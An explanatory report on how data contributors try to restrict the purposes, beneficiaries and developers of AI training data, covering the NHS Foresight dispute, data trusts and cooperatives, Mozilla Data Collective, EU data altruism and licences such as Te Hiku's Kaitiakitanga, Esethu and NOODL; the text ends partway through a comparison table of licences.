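# Purpose-restricted data and what AI models learn from it

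## What does it mean to restrict the purpose of contributed data?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code, and in specialised cases from private records such as patients' notes. The people and organisations behind that material are its contributors, whether they gave it to a developer or just put it online. Some contributors want nothing to do with AI. Others would accept only certain uses, so they try to attach conditions to what they give.

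Data protection law has long restricted how personal data can be used, through a rule called purpose limitation. Whoever collects personal data must state a purpose by the time of collection, and may not later process the data in ways that depart from that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, find a version of the rule as early as 1973, in the American Fair Information Practice Principles. The drafters had stored records in mind, and most of the difficulty in restricting data for AI arises because a trained model is a different kind of object.

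### Purposes, beneficiaries and developers

A purpose restriction either allows data to be used only for a stated purpose or forbids its use for one. In England, for example, the health secretary directed NHS England, which runs the public health service, to collect records from family doctors (GPs) during the pandemic. NHS England's *Transparency notice GPES data for pandemic planning and research COVID 19* ties the collection and linking of those records to "COVID-19 purposes". Researchers later used them in training Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health from the de-identified records of 57 million people. In June 2025 the GPs' joint IT committee protested that it had not known about this use, and NHS England paused the project, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

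The doctors doubted whether training an AI model fell within the scope of the collection at all, and the chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners raised this concern in a statement (RCGP, 2025). The use was not plainly forbidden. Foresight was then limited to Covid-19 research, according to Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025), and NHS England could point to a data sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. Whoever sets a purpose restriction can also change it, and in this case that was a minister rather than the patients. Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reported that the government planned to open the pandemic records to other studies whose participants had given explicit consent. The campaign group medConfidential, which is hostile to the project, writes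 in *The Adolescent Health Study* that a new direction authorised this reuse in 2026, and that Foresight's own page still listed the project as paused.

A beneficiary restriction limits who may gain from the data. Cosmos is a pool of de-identified records from health systems that use software from the American company Epic. It covered more than 300 million patients in August 2025, and a council elected by the participating health systems governs it. According to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), only health systems that contribute data may use Cosmos or its "downstream applications". The phrase "downstream applications" extends the restriction from the records to anything built from them, including models. This arrangement benefits hospitals directly and patients only through them.

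Under a developer restriction, only certain developers, or certain kinds of developer, may use the data. Websites impose such restrictions by barring some crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) and admitting others. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined the largest sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. In April 2024, sites holding 25.9% of that text barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. Some of the gap may arise because OpenAI's crawlers are better known, since site owners can bar a crawler by name only if they have heard of it.

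A purpose restriction is harder to check than a developer restriction. Checking a developer restriction only requires knowing who holds the data, while checking a purpose restriction requires knowing what somebody does with it, possibly years later and in another company.

### Terms beforehand or objection afterwards

Unlike web pages, the GP records and Cosmos data came from someone who could set terms before handing them over. A hospital can refuse to release its notes until the recipient signs an agreement. It can let researchers work on them only inside a secure environment where staff check results before release, as NHS England did with Foresight. It can also leave the decision to a data trust or a cooperative that bargains for many contributors at once.

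When someone posts a photograph or an essay online, a crawler can copy it without the collector agreeing to any limits on its use. Short of taking the work down or putting it behind a login, the contributor can usually only object, through a site's terms of service, an opt-out form or robots.txt, the file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Salvaggio (2024), in *Context, Consent, and Control*, an essay drawn from conversations with artists, archivists and policymakers, points out that this leaves contributors with the work of finding every model and refusing each one separately. People may also object to some uses of their data but not others. Salvaggio gives the example of someone who would happily help a tool that adjusts lighting to different skin tones, but is repelled by one that invents diverse-looking people for advertisements. In 2024, contributors had no mechanism for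 expressing that kind of preference.

Objections can also come too late. Salvaggio recounts how Stanford researchers captured a live stream from a San Francisco laundromat and shared it as a dataset. Chinese military researchers used it to study how people walk, and that work contributed to a system for identifying Uighurs. By the time Stanford withdrew the dataset, the system already existed.

Handing data over under terms is better, but the recipient can still pass on a copy. To address this, *Catch-Only-One* (2025) proposes recoding the data into "non-transferable examples" that one authorised model can use but other models get little from. Even if the method works, it restricts only which model can use the data, so the authorised model could still use it for any purpose.

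### A hospital's notes, step by step

Suppose a hospital offers its clinical notes for research into diagnosis, on condition that nobody uses them to price insurance. The notes could reach a model in several ways, and the condition applies differently to each.

The hospital has the most control at the collection stage, when the developer obtains the notes, because it can still refuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier discuss a similar case, in which psychiatric patients give voice recordings to a clinical research group, and the data could end up serving an insurer in two ways. The group might pass on the dataset, which the insurer then uses to train its own model, or it might pass on the finished model. A contract that restricts only one of these transfers would still allow the other.

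During filtering, developers remove duplicates, junk and unwanted material, then merge the rest into a single plain-text collection. They can enforce a restriction at this stage if each document still has a label giving its origin and terms. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented multilingual model, describes consent filters that run alongside the filters for toxicity and quality. If the label was lost in an earlier merge, a hospital's notes look like any other medical text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automated filters can also discard unrestricted text, such as legitimate writing in African American English and other dialects.

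**Pretraining.** The model learns to predict text from the whole collection. Some of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained on about 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data in a middle stage. A hospital with a hundred million tokens of notes would supply one in 220,000 of the pretraining tokens. The only control at this stage is whether to include the notes. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a one-time decision, because ordinary training provides no way to track or control the influence of particular data afterwards.

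Post-training is further training that shapes how the model answers. A developer could use it to train the model to decline questions about insurance premiums. That changes what the model will readily do but leaves most of its abilities in place, so an insurer could instead ask how likely a person is to need hospital care within five years. Terms that permit use of the data at one stage of training but not another are also unreliable. *K2-Horizon* describes adding examples of models acting as agents during the middle stage instead of saving them for post-training, so a clause allowing "fine-tuning only" might mean different things at two companies.

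The notes can also be kept out of training and used only for retrieval, in a searchable store. When a clinician asks a question, software finds the relevant notes and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, do not change. Here a purpose restriction works most like an ordinary rule about files, because the software can check who is asking and why, and if the hospital deletes a note, the next search will not find it. Shi and colleagues mention a comparable need in programming, where an assistant's suggestions should draw only on the internal code that a given engineer may see. The drawback is that the model can consult the retrieved notes but does not gain the skill that training on all of them might have given it.

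### Why the condition does not travel into the weights

Training repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. The model predicts the next token of a text, the software works out how each weight contributed to the error, and it nudges the weights to make the error smaller. In the simplest version,

final weights = starting weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where η is a small step size and each g is the direction in which the error on one batch of text grows fastest. On paper it looks as if one could keep a list and take the hospital's terms back out of the sum. But the model computes each g from the weights that all the earlier batches left behind, so without the hospital's notes every later term would have been different as well. The finished model, in any case, contains only the total. Unlearning methods try to approximate the missing subtraction.

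*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario almost identical to the hospital's. Patients consent to medical research, and years later the hospital contributes their records to the pretraining of a general model, which other companies use commercially. Some patients withdraw after their records have already influenced the model's weights.

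Even a perfect record of which data shaped which weights would not solve the hospital's problem. Suppose the notes teach the model to estimate the chance that a person with certain symptoms will develop heart failure. A doctor uses the estimate to order a scan, and an insurer uses it to raise a premium. The model uses the same ability and does the same calculation in both cases. The hospital wants to forbid a use of the answer, and nothing inside the model corresponds to that use. The person who pays the higher premium may never have been a patient at that hospital, which is why Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that rights belonging to the people in the training data are not enough on their own.

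Purposes are harder to restrict for general models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers assemble training collections for purposes that no one specified when the data was first gathered. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, asks for details such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether it is mainly for research or commerce in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer might provide all of these by describing its model as a general assistant for sale, but that description could still cover insurance pricing.

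Anonymisation opens another gap. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that once a dataset or model counts as anonymous, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) no longer restricts it to the original purpose. In a later opinion, the EDPB narrows this gap by declining to presume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, but it also confirms that the GDPR does not apply to operating a model when no personal data is involved. A developer who protects patients' identities well may therefore weaken the legal force of the conditions those patients set on the use of their data.

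So the limit has to attach to something other than the data, and one candidate is the whole model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected, and that anyone who trains on a dataset must be able to prove what those purposes were. They expect this to help research, because contributors could trust that results would stay within those purposes. The rule is clear enough for a narrow diagnostic model but severe for a general one, which could serve only the purposes that all its datasets permit. The hospital's notes, one token in 220,000, would restrict the entire model to diagnosis research, so most developers would leave them out.

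A restriction might instead apply to part of a model. Shi and colleagues train separate modules on separate datasets, so an operator can switch one off. The hospital could then insist that its module run only in diagnostic tools, though someone would still have to check that it does.

The remaining candidates are the model's users. Most major AI companies already publish acceptable-use policies for their models, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), so a ban on insurance pricing would be easy to write but harder to enforce. The same paper describes many datasets and models built from OpenAI's outputs despite terms against using them to train competitors. Hosted access, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest for risky models, makes such a ban easier to enforce because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and admits only users whose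 application fits the purpose. The developer loses that check once people can download the weights.

### What a model can lose

A model trained without the hospital's notes may be worse at diagnosis. This loss of ability shows up as a lower score on tests of that skill. The size of the drop depends on whether other training text covers the same material, which it probably does for common diseases.

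Lost coverage is easier to miss. Suppose the hospital serves a community whose members describe pain in their own dialect. Without the notes, the model's answers for that community might get noticeably worse while its average test score barely changed. Coverage of subjects can also shrink. Longpre and colleagues expected collections that respect robots.txt to contain less news and social media, and more pages from organisations and online shops.

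Contributors who refuse may also differ in their values from those who agree, so a model trained on the remaining text could answer contested political or moral questions differently, even if it knew just as much. Researchers can measure this shift by comparing the answers of models trained with and without the restricted text. However, they cannot mark many of these answers right or wrong, as they would a diagnosis, because people disagree about what a good answer would be.

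## Who can hold data on contributors' behalf and set the terms?

In the Foresight dispute, a minister had set the terms for the GP records and could change them. A patient who objected had little to bargain with. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) points out that a few data points probably make no significant difference to a finished model, so a developer loses almost nothing by ignoring one person's conditions. Contributors may do better if someone negotiates for many of them at once.

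The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) compares three ways to hold data on contributors' behalf and set the terms: a data trust, a data cooperative, and a contract between organisations. A working group of legal, technical and policy experts wrote it, mainly with UK law in mind. The three differ mainly in who makes decisions and what a contributor can do about a bad one.

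### How a data trust works

In an ordinary trust, someone hands over an asset such as money or a house, and trustees manage it for named beneficiaries. In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, proposed that people do the same with their rights over personal data. Data protection law already lets people ask for copies of their data, object to some uses and demand erasure, but each person has to do this separately with each company. In a "bottom-up" data trust, a group of people pool those rights and a trustee exercises them for the whole group. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different aims, so people could pick one that suited them.

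The trust therefore holds a set of rights, and the data can stay where it is. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, contributors hand over either the rights themselves or the "beneficial interest" in them, which roughly means the entitlement to any benefit from them. Handing over the beneficial interest may be safer, because a right such as erasure belongs to a particular person, who may not be able to transfer it.

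Trustees owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty to act in the beneficiaries' interests and not their own, and a court can enforce that duty. Suppose the patients of the hospital in the last section set up a trust whose terms allow research into diagnosis and forbid insurance pricing. When a developer wants the notes, the trustees negotiate for the patients and can use the pooled rights to object. The patients can ask for a say in each decision or leave the judgement to the trustees. If the trustees sell an insurer access to the notes, the patients can take them to court. But if the developer breaks its contract, the trustees, much like anyone else with a contract, have to discover the breach and then sue.

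Under Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal, a dissatisfied contributor could leave and join another trust. The old trustee would lose the authority to exercise the contributor's rights, so it could no longer agree to new uses of the data. Leaving would not remove anything from a model already trained on the data. Chan and colleagues think a trust could still help, because it would know which developers had received the data and could press all of them for erasure.

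People also use the word "trust" more loosely. Wendy Hall, who chaired the working group, recalls in the foreword that a 2017 government review she co-wrote used "data trust" for any institution that looked after data in a trustworthy way. Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, later ran into controversy over its plans for Toronto's waterfront, and Hall concludes from this that the name alone is not enough. Unless trust law or an equivalent duty binds the organisation, contributors can rely only on its promise.

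### Cooperatives and contracts

The members of a data cooperative own it equally and decide together what happens to the pooled data, so they do not have to rely on a trustee's judgement. Cooperatives were already running in 2021, when the Ada Lovelace Institute still described data trusts as models that needed testing. But those who run a cooperative may have to serve all the members at once, or get them to agree. If 55% of a patients' cooperative vote to admit a drug company, the other 45% must accept it or leave. A cooperative also needs contracts to bind outsiders, so it has the same problem as a trust once a developer has the data.

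Contracts suit organisations that already hold data and want to share it for an agreed purpose. They can be very precise, and the parties can appoint an independent steward to grant access and enforce the terms. However, the people described in the data are usually not parties to the contract. In Epic's Cosmos, for example, the health systems rather than the patients elect the governing council.

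Few projects fit these categories neatly. The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) includes a survey of 45 people who were building such projects or working on related topics. Many projects performed some functions of a data trust, but performing all of them, including providing independent trustees with fiduciary duties, remained difficult. The report's examples include Salus.coop, whose participants made decisions collectively, and MIDATA, one of its three case studies of groups making their data available for the benefit of society. Another example is Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned by drivers, which analysed their data to help them improve their performance. Because its members were also the users, the data served a purpose that benefited the people who contributed it, which is harder to achieve when the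 user is a company training a general model.

Paid access is another option. The Mozilla Foundation describes Savvy Coop, an American cooperative that lets patients share their experiences with companies for a fair fee.

In *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) concede that cooperatives have spread slowly in the digital economy. Their newer examples include ventures in digital art and web browsing, but the founders and executives wrote the case studies, so they are better evidence of what people are trying than of what works. An earlier Mozilla Foundation study concluded that projects of this kind in farming, health and transport were not a credible challenge to the "entire surveillance economy".

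### A public trust for training data

Chan and colleagues propose a much larger institution, a single national trust in a country with a lot of AI development, such as the US or the UK, that controls access to the training data commercial developers need most. The trust would crawl the web itself, then clean, document and license the results. Where a site forbids scraping, the trust would ask it to let its users opt in. The trust would also seek the ratings and example answers that paid annotators produce for post-training, and the private user data that companies such as Google hold in email and search. Users could transfer that private data voluntarily, or the government could order the companies to hand it over.

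In return for access to the trust's data, a developer would pay a share of its revenue and promise to train on no other data. The money could go to an artists' fund, for instance, much as Canada distributes a levy on cassettes and CDs to its artists. The trust could also demand audits and require the developer to offer the model only through an interface that limits how fast people can use it, which would make it harder to mass-produce junk text.

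This differs quite a bit from what Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. The trustees would act for the public as a whole, so an illustrator whose site allows scraping might benefit from the artists' fund but would have no guaranteed veto over any particular use. The trust could still refuse whole projects.

To check the promise, the trust would hide pairs of inputs and answers in its data, which a model should reproduce only if it had trained on that data. The developer would also give the trust copies of the model saved during training, and the trust could repeat parts of the training to test whether its data alone produced them. The company running the servers would then confirm that the model on sale was the one the trust had examined. Chan and colleagues do not know whether any way of hiding the pairs meets all their requirements. They also acknowledge that the checks would be expensive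 and that, if only the developer has the final weights, little can be done to confirm which model it sells.

Developers would need a reason to accept the trust's terms. A law could require the trust's authorisation for any commercial model trained on scraped data. Without such a law, the trust could award a certificate like the Fair Trade label, but this would work only if enough customers cared about it to cover the extra cost. The trust could also make compliance convenient. Gathering and cleaning data is expensive, and most text in a web crawl comes without a licence, so developers who take it run a legal risk. A trust with the power to license such text could remove much of that risk.

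Developers can get data elsewhere. Chan and colleagues consider an outright ban on scraping infeasible, and a company that has already crawled the web has little reason to pay royalties for a second copy. They say the trust's data should match or beat what developers can collect themselves. They expect the trust's expertise to give it an advantage over "all but the most well-resourced model developers", but that exception covers the companies whose power the trust is supposed to check. A voluntary scheme would probably attract mostly smaller firms, and a legal requirement would reach the large ones only for business in the country that passed it.

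Developers can also have models write training data. In 2023 Chan and colleagues cited one experiment in which feedback from a model improved on human feedback alone, and another in which artificial pretraining data gave a good part of the benefit of human text. They concluded that a trust should start early, before human data lost its bargaining value. Model-written text has since become routine in training, which weakens the case for a trust over the general web. It does less to weaken the case for a trust over material that no model has been trained on and no crawler can reach, such as a hospital's notes or recordings of a language with little presence online. The people who hold such data are probably the ones who can set terms, if anyone can.

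### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective began with speech in small languages. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the maker of Firefox, already ran Common Voice, an open collection of over 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, contributed by more than a million people. When generative AI took off, some contributing communities began to ask who gained from open data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Others still wanted their data open to everyone. The new platform, which officially launched in November 2025, lets each dataset's owner choose whether to make it open.

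The Mozilla Data Collective had over 300 datasets at launch, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, the Mozilla Foundation (2026) reported when the collective became a separate British company. The datasets include oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland.

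On Mozilla Data Collective, an owner can publish a dataset openly, ask for attribution, allow only research or educational use, restrict access by geography or charge a fee. According to the datalicenses.pages.dev catalogue entry *Mozilla Data Collective*, owners can also limit downloads to certain types of user. The platform therefore allows purpose restrictions and developer restrictions, and an owner who wants a beneficiary restriction can write one into a custom licence. Each dataset comes with a datasheet explaining its intended uses.

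In May 2026 the collective began testing a feature called Request to Access. A developer applies for the dataset, and the owner sees who is asking and checks the intended use. The developer can't download the data until the owner approves. This lets a community without lawyers refuse at the collection stage, where a refusal works best.

Owners keep all of any fee they charge, and the downloader pays the platform another 5%, so a $1,000 licence costs the downloader $1,050. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) described these fees at launch, but the first paid datasets did not arrive until 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*.

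After someone downloads the data, enforcing the licence is largely up to the owner. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Use* (2025) forbid any use outside the purposes in the owner's licence, but Mozilla is not a party to that licence. Under Mozilla's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), which predate the move to Britain, the owner's "sole recourse" for a breach is against the downloader, and Mozilla may monitor compliance but does not have to. Mozilla can close an offender's account, and the offender must then delete all copies of the data unless the owner's licence provides otherwise.

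If a Cameroonian association licensed its Mada recordings for education only, and a company used them to train a telephone sales bot, the association itself would have to discover the misuse and bring a claim, perhaps in a foreign court. Watermarks and tags specific to each user, which the Mozilla Foundation lists among its safeguards, could help trace a leaked copy to the account that downloaded it. They would be less useful for finding out how an approved downloader had used the recordings in its own training runs.

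The people in a dataset have less say than the word "collective" suggests. An organisation usually uploads the data and guarantees that it has the necessary consents, so a speaker has only as much say as that organisation allows. Personal data and health information need Mozilla's written approval, so the hospital's notes could not be uploaded alongside the newspapers without it. The 2025 terms also gave Mozilla exclusive hosting rights unless the owner opted out. Having a single host makes stray copies easier to control but ties the owner more closely to the platform.

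The collective is legally a marketplace, not a data trust. Its founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, says it can support trusts as well as ordinary licences. A trust could sensibly use it to distribute data, but the fiduciary duty would still have to come from the trust.

### Data altruism in the EU

The EU has tried to certify stewards. Its Data Governance Act, passed in 2022, created a public register for "data altruism organisations", which collect data that people and companies donate for the general interest. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, gives the example of people donating records of their journeys to make public hospitals easier to reach.

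To be recognised as a data altruism organisation, a body must be not-for-profit and legally independent of any for-profit body, and it must run its altruism work through a separate structure. It must also disclose its sources of income when it applies, according to *Data altruism*, a guide from the Czech regulator CTU. The Spanish government's *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations* has a column for the general-interest aims each organisation promotes, so donors can at least see those aims. The register listed no organisation that had lost its registration.

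The scheme is now part of a wider argument about simplifying EU law. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would fold the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would leave "a lighter trust architecture for intermediation and altruism". More organisations might register under lighter rules, but donors would then learn less about an organisation from its registration.

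Euronews (2026) reported in May that attention was turning to the data proposals after a provisional deal on simplifying the AI rules. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was still revising its compromise text in June. In July, datos.gob.es still described data altruism as a "regulated reality".

### The case against stewards

The most obvious worry is that few people will join. If transferring data to a trust is voluntary, Chan and colleagues expect inertia, lack of interest and ignorance of data governance to keep numbers down. Compulsory transfer would solve this but take away the choice that stewardship is supposed to give people. Common Voice shows that many people will contribute to something they believe in, though recording a few sentences takes much less effort than taking part in votes on licensing.

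Leaving people out of decisions about their data also causes problems. The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute cite an English plan to open the GP records of 55 million people to planners and researchers. It was postponed in 2021, after critics complained that patients were getting no meaningful say.

Funding these organisations is harder. The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to $10 million to its collective and had spent half of that by May 2026. At a 5% fee, the platform would need $100 million in paid licences to earn $5 million. Cooperatives that depend on income from data face a similar problem, which may push them to approve buyers their members would rather refuse.

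Members may also disagree in ways that no vote can settle. Nicole and colleagues describe a "shared-blanket" problem, in which one person's data is often about other people too. Somebody who uploads their DNA to a genealogy site, for example, exposes relatives who never agreed. They favour many small cooperatives over a few large ones, which helps when people want different things but doesn't help relatives who belong to none of them.

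A steward that controls valuable data may also be captured through lobbying or bribery, and Chan and colleagues warn that developers might buy off individual data holders too. They suggest strict conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of funding and outside reviews of the board's decisions. Lewis-Jong offers a different protection, a company with its purpose built into its governance. By the founder's account, the company would cease to exist if it missed its mission targets.

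Governments can also put pressure on a steward, especially one they fund. Chan and colleagues imagine a trust that gives in to a government seeking data to build a model for its intelligence services, even though the trust thinks the privacy risks are too high. To guard against this, they would make their trust as independent as a central bank and let it keep part of the royalties. That would reduce the government's influence, but a trust that depends on royalties earns more each time it approves a use of the data.

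## How do licences limit purposes and beneficiaries?

Whoever controls a dataset, whether a trust, a cooperative or a single owner, has to write down what developers may do with it, usually in a licence. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) defines a licence as permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, a definition it takes from a seventeenth-century English case. A licence therefore binds only someone who needs that permission, whether because of copyright, because they signed a contract, or because the files are on a server they can't otherwise access.

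Many shared datasets carry open licences, which give everybody the same permissions in advance. The best-known licences come from the non-profit Creative Commons. CC0 waives all rights, and CC BY requires only credit. Other versions forbid commercial use (NC) or require anyone who adapts the work to share the result on the same terms (SA, for "share-alike"). Some communities whose languages have little data online found that none of these licences did what they wanted, so they wrote their own.

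### Te Hiku Media and guardianship

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia that belongs to five Māori tribes of New Zealand's far north. It began as a radio station in 1990 and built up an archive of elders speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so the archive had to go online to be of much use to them. But anyone who uploaded recordings to Google's services gave Google the right to make derivative works, a right that might cover training models for sale. Te Hiku launched its own platform in 2014 instead. Transcribing thousands of hours of recordings by hand was slow, so in 2018 it got funding to teach computers the language, which led to a transcription tool called Kaituhi and a synthetic Māori voice.

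Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence takes its name from a Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the caretaker of the recordings, not their owner. It decides on requests for access according to Māori custom rather than releasing the data openly. The licence requires any benefit from the data to flow back to its source, but sets no price or formula for this.

Outside developers can use Te Hiku's speech tools through an interface called the Papa Reo API. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that the API's licence forbids surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a binding agreement before they get access.

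Without the ban on building collections, a company could run years of Māori broadcasts through the transcription tool and train its own speech recogniser on the transcripts, even if it never used Te Hiku's recordings. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models this way as a violation. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also extends the guardianship beyond the recordings to "the models derived from the data".

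Te Hiku also restricts its own use of recordings. Its pronunciation app, Rongo, processes recordings on the user's phone and sends them to Te Hiku only if the user chooses to share them. Te Hiku may then use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revival of the language.

Much of this depends on trust. "Values" and "benefit" are broad words that a court might struggle to apply. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. Te Hiku can hold a developer to a signed agreement but has much less recourse against one who never signed.

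### Whisper and speech collected elsewhere

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total, but a lot for a language with so few recordings.

Members of Te Hiku's Papa Reo project objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI had found Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to make a derived work and release it openly (quoted in Willison, 2023). Their complaint did not depend on OpenAI having copied Te Hiku's archive, and a company that can find 1,381 hours of audio elsewhere does not have to sign Te Hiku's agreement.

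The dispute also reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user, mmitchell, proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used, then retraining Whisper without the Māori speech. A developer replied that only OpenAI could retrain it, because nobody else had the training data. He suggested blocking Māori transcription instead. Whisper predicts a label for the language before it transcribes, and anyone running the model can set the probability of the Māori label to zero. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the next person to download the model can leave the block out. It would also have stopped Māori speakers from using the model to transcribe their language, without telling them anything about the data. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku answered that they wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI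 had obtained it, and were not asking for access to the recordings.

### Esethu

The Esethu licence tries to make outsiders pay for commercial use. Lelapa AI, a South African research company, developed it with partners for a dataset of isiXhosa speech. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes this small dataset, which contains ten hours of reading by eight speakers.

Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users must ask for a separate licence and pay a fee, but African entities are exempt from the fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

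The commercial agreement also requires that all proceeds fund new datasets in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, other African languages. Speakers benefit from paid recording work and perhaps from better software, but they don't receive a dividend.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvesting licence income could expand the dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 within a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% a quarter. These figures seem inconsistent, because a year of that income adds up to about 16% of the original cost, which would buy fewer than two more hours at the same cost per hour.

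Neither the licence text nor the published extracts from the commercial agreement mention trained models. Rajab and colleagues have already used the recordings to improve an existing speech model and made the resulting models public. If a foreign company may use such a model freely, it has less reason to pay for the recordings.

### The Nwulite Obodo licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, sets different terms for different regions in a single document. Okorie and Omino, two African legal scholars, developed it with other researchers and launched it in Dakar in September 2024. A group at Maseno University in Kenya was the first community to adopt it, after people who had helped create a dataset of Dholuo speech chose the licence in workshops.

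CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises the licence (NOODL), which the Kenyan research centre helped draft. NOODL counts a country as "developing" if the World Bank does not class it as high-income. Users who are citizens and residents of developing countries can use, modify and share the data without paying royalties, but must credit the creators and share adaptations under the same terms. They must also verify where a recipient is before sending the data to a richer country. Users in richer countries must pay a royalty or provide some other benefit before they use the data. Users who break the terms lose their rights automatically, but regain them if they fix the breach within 30 days.

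The benefit could be money, access to computers, or a share in the work of building the product. The provider chooses the benefit, so an American company can't tell from the licence alone what it will have to give in return for the data. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, sees some value in this because the company has to talk to the community before it can start. He also finds the system underdeveloped and short of examples.

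Commentators disagree over what local companies may sell. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those countries, so they cannot sell products to their own communities. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. On Okorie and Omino's reading, a Nairobi start-up could sell a Dholuo voice assistant in Berlin but not in Kisumu, where people speak Dholuo. That seems odd for a licence meant to help African developers, and a start-up would want the question settled before investing.

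It is also unclear how far NOODL applies to trained models. Its share-alike term covers "adapted material", meaning a modified version that needs the provider's permission. Whether a trained model counts therefore depends on copyright law. The duty to provide a benefit is more certain because it applies to using the dataset, whether or not the resulting model is adapted material.

### Licences that restrict purposes

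Non-commercial terms are the most familiar purpose restriction. Creative Commons defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Compliance therefore depends on how the work is used, not on whether the user is a charity or a company. Okorie and Omino point out that the definition's ambiguity has left users unsure and may have cost creators income.

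AI training makes the ambiguity worse. A university might train a model for research on data licensed for non-commercial use and publish the weights, which a company then uses to build a paid service. The university's use seems non-commercial, and the company never used the data itself. Creative Commons licences also apply only where copyright law requires permission, so the non-commercial condition does not apply if a copyright exception already allows the training.

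Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, instead list forbidden uses. They were first proposed in 2018 and became widely known in 2022 through the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its version of the licence lets anyone use the model, including commercially, except for listed purposes such as harassment, medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Users pay nothing, but they must impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the model to. The terms also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained to imitate it.

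A RAIL licence can also cover a dataset, but the best-known examples cover models. In those, the developer writes the list of banned uses, and the people who supplied the training data have no say. For example, nobody may use the notes from the hospital in the first section to price insurance, but a ban on fully automated decisions would probably not stop an insurer whose staff approve each premium. The hospital would have to get its own clause added to the list before it handed over the notes.

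The licences compare as follows.

| Licence | Who may use it | For what | What they owe | Does it reach trained models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga (Papa Reo API) | Those who sign an agreement | Uses that fit Māori values; no surveillance or data mining | Benefit returns to the source | Yes, explicitly |
| Esethu | Anyone for research; commercial users on request | Research, or commercial use under a separate licence | Credit; a fee from non-African companies | Published terms do not mention them |
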